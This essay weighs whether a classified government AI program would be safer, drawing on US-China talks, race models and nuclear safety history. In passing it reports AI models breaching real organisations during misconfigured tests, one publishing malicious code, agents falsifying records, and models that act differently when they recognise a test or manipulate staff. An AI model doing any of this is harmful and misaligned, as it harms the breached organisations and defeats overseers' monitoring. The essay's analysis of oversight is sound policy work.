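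Scientists also meet without their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Western and Chinese researchers. At their 2024 meeting in Venice, the researchers proposed joint work on ways to verify claims about AI systems. Two of Bucknall's co-authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises these dialogues, so they have an interest in finding that cooperation is feasible.

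Much of the remaining exchange takes place through ordinary publication. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign co-author. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published a design for much deeper neural networks, which developers around the world adopted.

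### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have shared far less. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. That November the two presidents agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, but the official AI talks lapsed for two years.

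Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived talks between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments did not settle what counts as an incident or what each side would tell the other.

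Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to oblige its own companies by law to disclose serious accidents. The two sides would then need to settle how grave an accident must be before one tells the other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission.

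Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent instead announced that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

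The Cairo Review expects that the dialogue will, at best, help with crises. Even an offer to share a defensive version of Mythos with China would be "politically radioactive" in Washington.

### Which topics give the least away

Bucknall and colleagues ask what a country risks when it works on AI safety with a rival. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judge four areas of research against these risks:

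| Area | What cooperation could give away | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules and best practices, such as a shared definition of an AI incident | Little, because both sides write down what they already know | Better |
| Ways to verify claims, such as how much computing power a training run used | Details of chips and data center security; a partner might also build in a way to fake compliance | Better |
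| Shared research infrastructure, such as a computing cluster | Details of existing national systems; a partner might misuse or tamper with the computers | Worse |
| Testing methods | Techniques for getting the most out of a model and, in cyber tests, a country's own weak points | Worse |

The ranking is based on argument, and the risk of sharing varies within each area. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to improve its answers and is now part of the standing instructions of some products, so a rival that learns a similar technique from a joint test can use it to improve its own model. Testing whether a model gives biased answers doesn't reveal such techniques. Bucknall and colleagues also think that rivals could safely share information on how well their monitoring systems catch a misbehaving model, which matters a good deal for preventing loss of control.

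Countries can cooperate on verification research more easily than they can verify each other's AI projects. Two countries can design a tool together and publish its code so that anyone can check it for backdoors, but using the tool on a working project again requires a trade-off between transparency and security. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that arms inspectors could rely on physical measurements, such as the neutrons a warhead gives off, whereas nobody has a comparable measurement that shows whether an AI system will do harm.

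### What a classified program would cut off

Americans with security clearances must get advance approval for personal trips abroad and report close and continuing relationships with foreigners. A safety researcher in a classified project could still attend a conference in Singapore, but she could not discuss her own work there, and a friendship with a Chinese colleague might come up when her clearance was next reviewed. Many researchers would stop attending such conferences because of these restrictions.

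China already limits foreign contact, though it has not taken over its AI companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. Visits to China may also become harder. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : Washington met en garde ses entreprises contre des risques « accrus »* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, American officials warned companies that recent Chinese decrees could expose their managers to bans on entering or leaving the country. The warning covers business in general, but it is also relevant to AI researchers invited to China.

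The network of institutes would probably shrink. If the United States classified its test results, it could still pass them to Britain, Canada and Australia, with which it routinely shares intelligence. Kenya, another founding member, has no such arrangement. Joint tests of Chinese models also depend on China, and Quartz (2026) reports that officials there have discussed limiting overseas access to the most capable models.

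An incident channel would survive better than other forms of safety exchange, since governments are used to passing secrets to each other through such channels. However, the agency that ran the project would have to report its own accident, and the rival would learn from the report what the agency's models could do. For example, if AI agents from a secret US project broke into a Chinese ministry and left no trace of their origin, Washington would have to decide whether to admit responsibility.

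A government may prefer that its AI program use public research and publish almost nothing. But its rivals can do the same, and if two projects both withheld their results, each would have to discover the same faults on its own.

### Allies who lose access

Measures to keep AI from a rival can also cut off allies. The 18-day shutdown of two American models in June 2026 began when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving them to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the company could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

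Allied governments need these models partly to find weaknesses in their own networks before attackers do. Few of them could build a substitute, because the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that these governments negotiate guaranteed access, pool computing power with their neighbours and keep models with downloadable weights in reserve, though many of the best are Chinese.

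The June order concerned the use of finished models, which allies can test only if they are given access. An institute without access cannot look for faults that the Americans have missed. The order was temporary, but a military program could exclude allies permanently.

### Science after 1914

In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), the economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger break in scientific contact. The First World War separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany and the other Central Powers. After the war, Allied scientists kept their former enemies out of international associations and many conferences, and did not formally lift the boycott until 1926.

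Iaria and colleagues first checked that less knowledge was flowing between countries. After 1914, scientists cited recent foreign work less often, and the titles of papers from different countries became less similar. Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on leading foreign research with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. This comparison removes the effects of the war that both groups shared, such as shortages of money and staff.

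Scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals, produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. The drop was twice as large for those who had relied on the most cited 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent. Losing access to the best research did the most harm, and in AI the best work on controlling the most capable models is likely to come from the few projects that have such models, which are the ones a government would classify.

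The study measures science as a whole, so it does not show that safety research would suffer more than other research. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might welcome a general slowdown, but safety could slow more than capabilities. A well-funded classified program could make up for some of the lost exchange on capabilities by spending more on chips. This is harder to do for safety, because a project may not know what it has failed to look for.

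### What nuclear rivals told each other

Governments can share safety knowledge while keeping nearly everything else secret. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so sharing the designs helped protect the United States. Bucknall and colleagues write that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

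In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, to try out ways of checking compliance with a treaty that limited the size of tests. Contacts grew after the Soviet Union collapsed. The directors of the American weapons laboratories visited their Russian counterparts in 1992, and scientists from both countries later ran joint experiments and improved the protection of Russian nuclear material. Russia ended most of this cooperation in 2014.

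People with clearances on both sides evidently can work together, which counts against the claim that classification rules out exchange. But the laboratory contacts began when the rivalry had faded and Russia needed the money. The locks are better evidence because the United States shared them at the height of the Cold War, though this was more than a decade after the first Soviet test. An AI project could go from a promising model to a dangerous one in much less time.

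AI safety methods may also be harder to separate from the weapon than locks on nuclear bombs are. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but training a model on human feedback makes it more useful as well as better behaved.

### Whether it helps to see how close a rival is

Some theorists think rivals may be safer if they know less about each other's progress. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise everyone gets nothing. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e is the enmity between them.

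Suppose two teams can see each other's capability and one leads by Δ. If the leader sets its safety level at s, the team behind can still win by setting its own just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, and accepting defeat is worth (1 − e)s, so it will accept defeat as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. A leader with a small lead therefore has to give up nearly all its precautions to keep the other team from trying to win.

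If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose a safety level of μ/(2e). When μ and e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The two teams' capabilities differ by a third on average, so if both teams know them, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent. This knowledge makes the race safer only if the lead is larger than one half, which happens in a quarter of races.

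Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that information about a rival can raise or lower the risk, depending on the race. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the smallest lead guarantees victory. If luck also played a part, a team level with its rival would gain less by dropping its last precautions, so learning that they were level would do less harm.

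Officials who cannot see a rival's classified project still guess at its progress and often fear the worst, so classification does not produce the calm ignorance assumed in the model. In 1942 the United States was racing a German bomb program that the German army was giving up. In the model, a leading side that wrongly believes the race is level behaves as recklessly as it would if the race really were level, and an accurate report of the gap would make it more careful.

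These models deal with knowledge of a rival's progress, but most safety exchange involves sharing methods. Suppose the leader shares a technique that halves the speed each team loses by being safe. Teams that can see each other's progress can then be twice as safe for any given lead, up to the maximum, and the average chance of disaster in the example falls from 67 to about 42 percent. But if the technique also improves the rival's AI enough to halve the lead, the leader's safety level returns to its original value.

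## Whether state security discipline makes dangerous work more careful

In the race models, each team decides for itself how much speed to give up for safety. Supporters of a takeover expect a state agency to give up more than a company would. The argument of Harris and Harris that haste leaves the labs open to spies would apply to accidents too. On this view, military and weapons programs work more carefully than companies because of five practices:

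- Authority to stop work: someone who does not answer for the schedule can halt a job until it is safe.
- Written procedures: staff follow tested instructions and justify any departure from them in writing.
- Controlled access: only trained and trusted people can reach the dangerous equipment.
- Personal accountability: a named person signs for each decision.
- Freedom from product deadlines: nobody loses customers if the work takes another month.

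Of the five measures, only controlled access has much to do with keeping secrets. A company could adopt the other four, or a law could impose most of them, without classifying anything.

### Keeping secrets and preventing accidents

Security clearance investigators assess whether a person might betray the country, not whether they can handle plutonium. Some security measures also improve safety. Locked doors keep out both spies and untrained visitors, and records of who changed what can expose both sabotage and honest mistakes. But secrecy can also keep the people closest to a hazard from knowing about it.

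In his memoirs, the physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy created a danger at the wartime enrichment works in Oak Ridge. Army officers there knew roughly how much enriched uranium would make a bomb and kept each batch smaller than that. They did not know that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount of uranium in solution can start a chain reaction. A visiting colleague from Los Alamos noticed the danger. Feynman went to Oak Ridge and told the Army that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the material behaved. The Army agreed to tell them.

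### Rickover's reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the US Navy and the Energy Department, is responsible for the reactors on American warships from design to disposal. Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, founded it in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. The office and its contractors, formally called the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), reported 97 working reactors at the end of 2024 and more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation. NASA (2003) studied the office and reported that it had never had a reactor accident.

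According to NASA's account, the office's shipyard inspectors turn up unannounced on any shift and can stop an unsafe operation immediately. An engineer who wants to make a change sends a letter to every technical section the change might affect. Anyone who still disagrees after discussion writes a dissent, and the admiral in charge considers both the letter and the dissent before deciding. The two laboratories that design the reactors must submit their recommendations without first finding out what headquarters wants to hear, and each reviews the other's designs.

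The main contractors earn a fixed fee, with no bonus for speed. The director serves for eight years, long enough to face the consequences of his own decisions. Staff report very small faults. Congressional auditors who read more than 1,700 incident reports in 1991 found mostly things like blown fuses and loose wires. The office avoids changing a design unless the benefit is clear.

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program has a reactor safety section, but the section has no veto. Every engineer is responsible for the safety of his or her own work, and the section's head is one of about 25 managers who report to the admiral in charge of the program. After the Three Mile Island accident, Rickover (1979) told Congress that the program's principles included technical competence, responsibility, facing the facts and conservative design (*1979 Rickover Testimony (5/24/1979) on Safety Philosophy*).

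Most of the office's technical requirements are secret, so secrecy does not prevent careful work. But information travels widely inside the program, and engineers study disasters at other organizations. By 2003 more than 5,000 staff had attended a seminar on NASA's decision to launch the shuttle Challenger. A program that kept each engineer inside one compartment would lose much of this shared learning.

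Much of the evidence on the naval reactor office comes from the office itself. One of its directors signed off on the accuracy of NASA's description. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, who work for the program, report in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (2026) that its ships and bases have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year near shore since 1971. Earlier surveys by the Environmental Protection Agency agreed with the Navy's. The record on land is worse. According to GAO's *Environmental Liabilities*, the office has to clean up contamination that its operations caused at Energy Department sites. It puts the cost at $6.5 billion across four sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026).

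### After the Thresher

The submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, and all 129 people aboard died. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. Seawater probably burst through a pipe joint into the engine room and shorted out electrical equipment. The reactor shut down, which left the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

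The submarine Thresher was a secret military project with plenty of discipline. Yet during its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested only 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints, and only on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those tested were substandard. If the rest were similar, the submarine sailed with more than 400 substandard joints.

Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program meant only to keep water out of submarines and to get them back to the surface if any gets in. Three offices share control. One sets the technical requirements, one manages the submarine's construction or repair, including cost and schedule, and one audits the work. Any of them can stop a submarine's certification until the others have dealt with its objection. Certification also requires signed records of materials, welds and tests. In annual training,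 staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

Sullivan told Congress that the United States lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men and was not SUBSAFE-certified. This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost three submarines, about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about seven over the following 40 years. The improvement is still large, though better designs probably account for some of it.

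Discipline in SUBSAFE also weakened with success. After nearly two decades without a loss, reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency and staff who had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. The Navy set up the independent audit office in 1985, when it was already worried about the quality of the work. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, admitted that she had faked strength tests on steel for Navy submarines over some three decades. A similar rule for AI would have to account for agents that falsify records, as some did during the attack on Hugging Face. SUBSAFE is still in use, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains ships.

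### Near misses in nuclear command

The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He was testing two theories. Some researchers thought that organisations could run hazardous technology almost without accidents if their leaders put safety first, trained people constantly, built in backups and learned from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that serious accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. The nuclear forces looked like a good case for the optimists, since they had money, discipline and every reason to be careful. Sagan found a long series of near misses instead:

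- On the night of October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which he took for a saboteur, and set off an alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. The intruder was probably a bear.
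- A day later, crews in California launched a long-range missile on a test scheduled before the crisis. Other missiles at the same base had just received nuclear warheads, which Soviet observers might have known.
- On October 28, radar operators reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida. Someone had loaded a test tape into the system just as a satellite appeared.
- In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an American radar base at Thule, Greenland, and scattered plutonium over the ice. It was there to confirm that the base still existed if communications failed. If it had destroyed the base, officers at home might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

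The Duluth alarm is most relevant to a project that expects sabotage, because guards looking for saboteurs will sometimes see one who isn't there. The bomber that crashed at Thule was itself flying as a safety measure.

Sagan also doubted that strict military control prevents accidents. He argued that it can produce excessive loyalty, secrecy and contempt for outside experts, and that organisations sometimes hide failures to protect their reputation, so officers learn less from near misses than they should. He accepted that no weapon had gone off by accident and no accidental war had begun, but thought this was partly luck.

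### Safer bombs, sixteen years late

In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion. An engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that makes the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

In 1968 the Pentagon set a standard that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident such as a fire or crash should be no more than one in a million. By the early 1970s Sandia's engineers had a design that could meet it. The design isolated the detonators behind strong switches that let current through only after receiving a unique signal. It also included parts designed to fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the switches could fail. In 1974 Sandia's management warned the government that some older weapons on bombers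 did not meet the standard and urged it to refit or retire them.

Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) describes how engineers could advise on nuclear weapons safety, but the military made the decisions and preferred to spend money on new weapons rather than refit old ones. Bombers stood on alert for years with the older designs, ready to take off beside tanks of fuel. In 1990, after the directors of the weapons laboratories had raised the problem in Congress, the Defense Secretary removed one of the most worrying missiles from the alert bombers. By then the written safety standard had existed for 22 years, and a design that met it had existed for well over a decade.

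### Contamination behind the fence

The Hanford plant in Washington State made plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki and for much of the later American arsenal. By the end of 1947 it had released roughly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, compared with about 15 in the Three Mile Island accident. In December 1949 operators deliberately released several thousand more curies, in part to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind drank milk from cows that had grazed on contaminated grass, and they did not learn the scale of the releases until the government published old records in 1986.

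The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium cores for warheads. After a large fire in 1969, independent scientists found plutonium in the soil outside the plant's boundary. Much of it had come from leaking drums that the plant had stored outdoors for years.

The Energy Department maintained that hazardous-waste law did not apply to its nuclear weapons plants until a court ruled against it in 1984. In 1989 the FBI raided one of those plants, Rocky Flats. Federal auditors found that year that the department's bonuses to Rockwell, the plant's contractor, did not adequately reflect the plant's safety and environmental problems. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million.

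These plants had fences, clearances, written rules and armed guards, and they mostly kept their secrets from the public. Secrecy did not cause every leak, but it meant that outsiders could not object until later.

### What the careful programs had

Military command cannot explain the difference between these two groups, because both were under it, and the physics cannot explain it either. In January 1961 an Army reactor in Idaho killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod out too far by hand. That July the cooling system failed on the Soviet submarine K-19, and eight sailors died of radiation within weeks. In 1985 a reactor on another Soviet submarine exploded during refuelling and killed ten people. The Soviet navy ran the same kind of ship as the American navy under stricter secrecy, and had a far worse safety record.

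Several other conditions seem to matter more:

| Condition | Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE | Warheads and weapons plants | A classified AI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | Technical officials have it | Safety engineers could mostly only advise | Depends on its founding law |
| Who gets hurt | Crews, shipbuilders on sea trials | Often people outside, who did not know | Possibly everyone |
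| Practice | Thousands of reactor-years | Many small releases, few severe weapons accidents | Few comparable training runs |
| Science | Well understood | Well understood, though early plants knew less about health effects | Nobody can reliably predict a model's goals |
| Pace of change | Slow and deliberate | Rapid expansion early in the Cold War | New models within months |

A government could give an AI program some of these conditions. Congress could let a technical office stop a training run, give the office's head a long term and forbid bonuses for speed. Rivalry with another country would not rule this out. Rickover was racing the Soviet Union and got a nuclear submarine to sea in under seven years.

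Practice would be much harder for an AI project to get. If every naval reactor carries the same small risk of an accident each year, 7,600 reactor-years without one make it very likely that the risk is below about one in 2,500 a year. An AI project would have to complete thousands of training runs safely under similar conditions to show the same for them. By then it would have built many generations of more capable models, and the early runs would be weak evidence about the later ones.

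Rickover also began without a long record. His engineers built full-sized prototypes on land and tested them before sending a crew to sea. AI developers can test models in sealed environments, but a model, unlike a reactor, may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### When politicians direct the scientists

Careful engineers need leaders who give them room to work. *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, examines why many countries failed to build a nuclear bomb. He found that all seven dedicated weapons projects launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched later, three had succeeded by the time he wrote, in about 17 years on average.

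Hymans blames much of the slowdown on how leaders treated their scientists. Where institutions were weak, rulers could interfere directly in the work, setting impossible deadlines, promoting loyal people over able ones and punishing those who brought bad news. Professional standards collapsed, and staff hid problems. His main example is Iraq under Saddam Hussein. Hymans accepts that tighter controls on nuclear exports after 1970 also contributed, but he doesn't consider them the main cause.

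Hymans's study measures how quickly states got a bomb, not how safely they worked. Still, an engineer who is afraid to admit a delay will probably also be afraid to admit a danger. By Hymans's reasoning, the United States should have less of this problem than Iraq did, because American scientists have strong professional institutions, and journalists and courts limit what politicians can do to them. Classification would weaken some of those protections. A White House that wanted a superintelligence before an election could pressure a secret project directly, and the project's scientists could not appeal to colleagues elsewhere.

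### Lapses at companies and in the military

AI companies showed in 2026 that they lack some of the discipline of the submarine programs. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of them, Mythos 5, published malicious code in a public software library, and the code ran on 15 systems. Misconfigured tests also led to breaches by Meta and Google models. A rule like SUBSAFE's would have required signed evidence that the network was closed before any such test began. Regulators could impose that rule on private companies without taking them over, as they do with nuclear power plants.

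The military makes similar mistakes. In August 2007 an Air Force crew in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber for a flight to Louisiana. Staff believed the warheads were dummies, but they were nuclear. Several people skipped checks that would have revealed the error, and nobody noticed it for about 36 hours.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, want AI to meet the Pentagon's established safety standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI developers and safety groups use talk of an arms race with China to justify accepting more risk than defense systems have traditionally allowed. They point to Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about one death a year for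 every 10,000 people. He thought experts should estimate risks and society should decide which ones to accept.

Lab researchers have put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10 percent or more, so an AI project that applied anything like Starr's limit could not go ahead. But Khlaaf and Myers West call such risks speculative and are more concerned with unreliable models in weapons and critical infrastructure. They give the Cold War too much credit, since the releases at Hanford happened in the same period that Starr's limits were developed. Their strongest point for this debate is that the public has to help decide how much risk is acceptable, which it cannot do if the project is secret.

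Existing Pentagon rules only partly fit frontier AI. The military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks software by how much control it has over a hazard. When software could cause a catastrophe with no chance for a person to intervene, the developer must analyze its design and code and test it in depth. Nobody can analyze a large AI model this way, because its behavior depends on its weights rather than on instructions an engineer can read. A 2023 directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but allows a waiver for urgent military need. Both rules are meant for military systems, not for a general-purpose model in training.

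The department has also cut back on testing. In December 2024 its operational test office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled systems. Five months later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half, to 46. In his AI strategy of January 2026, he told officials to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and to aim to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their release. A company under Pentagon control on those terms would work to military deadlines instead of product deadlines.

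## Oversight inside a classified program

A classified AI program working to military deadlines would need someone who could tell its leaders that a model was not ready. Outside experts could do this only if the government gave them security clearances and let them inspect the model.

### Seven safety features

The fullest plan for such checks comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She takes no position on whether Washington should centralize AI development and asks only how to make a government project less dangerous. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, but does not say how many or which ideas came from them, so the plan depends on her arguments rather than on any expert consensus. It has seven features:

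1. Information escalation: technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, each time they scale up a model's computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list. Urgent warnings travel by a system like CRITIC, which carries intelligence alerts to the president and cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year. Staff who disagree with their managers can take the dispute to a three-person panel, through a stand-in if they want to remain anonymous.
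2. Pause protocols: any member of the technical staff can have a training run stopped by asking one designated colleague. That colleague has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people.
3. Board oversight: a civilian board of technical experts hears a safety case before training starts, after its first stage, before staff use the model, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. Each step needs more than a simple majority.
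4. Audit and risk monitoring: one team looks for flaws in the project's safety methods, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
5. A geopolitics division: a separate body tracks China's progress and plans for crises such as a military threat, stolen weights or a coup from inside the project. The builders do not run it, because they might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.
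6. A verification project: an Energy Department laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a treaty limiting AI. It sits outside the secret core, so its staff need less strict clearances and can work with foreigners.
7. A plan for automated research: the board limits what AI researchers may do and how much they may speed up the work. If they made development 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to check it.

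The board needs an act of Congress, because its decisions would bind the project. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants Congress to protect people who use the dissent channel. The president or the agency could set up most of the other features without a new law, but could also abolish them without one.

She hopes existing auditors, such as GAO, could do some of the work, with a specialist team for the technical part. Their access is not guaranteed either. In June 2026, Senator Gary Peters said the White House budget office was refusing to cooperate with at least 14 GAO audits, at least ten of them required by law, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration faces bipartisan pushback as lawmakers vet a slew of nominees* (2026).

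Managers of a project that expects sabotage have a reason to dislike the pause rule, since a disloyal employee could use it to delay the work. Hastings-Woodhouse would require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. She considers letting staff only request a pause, but fears this would be too slow if a model escaped control quickly. An hour is a short delay in a training run that lasts months, though managers might learn to ignore real alarms after repeated false ones.

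The bigger difficulty is that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's. A project that followed these rules would therefore have to stop, perhaps for a long time. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this, but officials who had started the project to beat China might not.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members met for two days under Robert Oppenheimer. They included some of the physicists who had built the atomic bomb, and they had access to the secret weapons data. They also spoke to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and to intelligence and State Department officials.

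None of the eight General Advisory Committee members who signed its report of October 30, 1949 endorsed the effort to build a hydrogen bomb. They gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but only full-scale tests could show whether a design worked, and a working bomb would have no upper limit on its power. Six members wrote that it should never be produced. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect any test that broke the pledge.

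The committee supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the same report, it urged the commission to study how to produce more bomb material and to step up work on smaller atomic weapons for the battlefield. It also asked the government to declassify enough about the hydrogen bomb to explain to the public why the United States did not want to build it.

Neither the committee nor the commission could stop anything. The commissioners wrote in a memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that the question could not "be finally resolved within the Commission". On January 31, 1950, President Truman met his three advisers on the matter for a few minutes. By one official's account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

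The public learned of the decision but not of the advice. That spring the commission made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue with an article on the bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The report stayed secret until 1974, but the commission used it against Oppenheimer at his security hearing in 1954. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the commission's lawyer read him the line about never producing the bomb and made him concede that it opposed the whole program.

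Whether the committee was right is still in dispute. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote in the 1970s in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that its opposition seemed basically correct. But the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped build his country's bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. The committee's majority had also thought the Soviets might not get the bomb within a decade, and the Soviets tested one in 1955. Experts with full access to classified information can therefore misjudge a rival. Open debate might have tested their judgement, and Truman's.

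### A reactor near Detroit

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time scientists and engineers who reviewed reactor designs for the same commission, accomplished more and worked under less secrecy. Around 1950, its predecessor's worries about a secret naval test reactor near Schenectady, New York, led General Electric to enclose the reactor in a huge steel sphere.

In June 1956 the committee reported that it had too little information to be sure that a planned experimental power reactor near Detroit would be safe for the public. The committee had access to the design but could only advise the commission, which kept the report from the public and allowed construction that August. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, had already told Congress about the committee's doubts.

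Murray's disclosure did not stop the reactor, which partly melted in 1966 without harming anyone. But in 1957 Congress established the committee by law, required it to review every application to build a power reactor, and required the commission to publish the committee's reports except where they were classified. Reports on a classified AI program would fall within that exception.

### Scientists who advise on request

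JASON is a group of academic scientists, most of them with security clearances, who have spent their summers on technical studies for the Pentagon and other agencies since 1960. Its members see what the sponsoring agency chooses to show them and answer the questions it asks, but they cannot halt a program.

In 1966 four JASON scientists studied what would happen if the United States used small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They found that the country would gain little and might expose its own forces to the same kind of attack. The government did not use the weapons, but nobody has shown that the study was the reason. The study stayed secret until the early 2000s. JASON had clearer influence in 1995, when it concluded that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without small nuclear tests. That August President Clinton backed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, though he also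 had other reasons to want one.

JASON is independent because its members have university jobs and the group chooses who joins. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to add members it had picked. JASON refused, and DARPA dropped its contract. Another Pentagon office soon took the group on, but only because it wanted the advice.

### Briefings to a few members of Congress

Congress can cut off a program's money, but briefing its leaders does not always act as a check. In 1944 the War Department told a few leaders of Congress about the Manhattan Project mainly so that they would help it get money without public debate, and they did.

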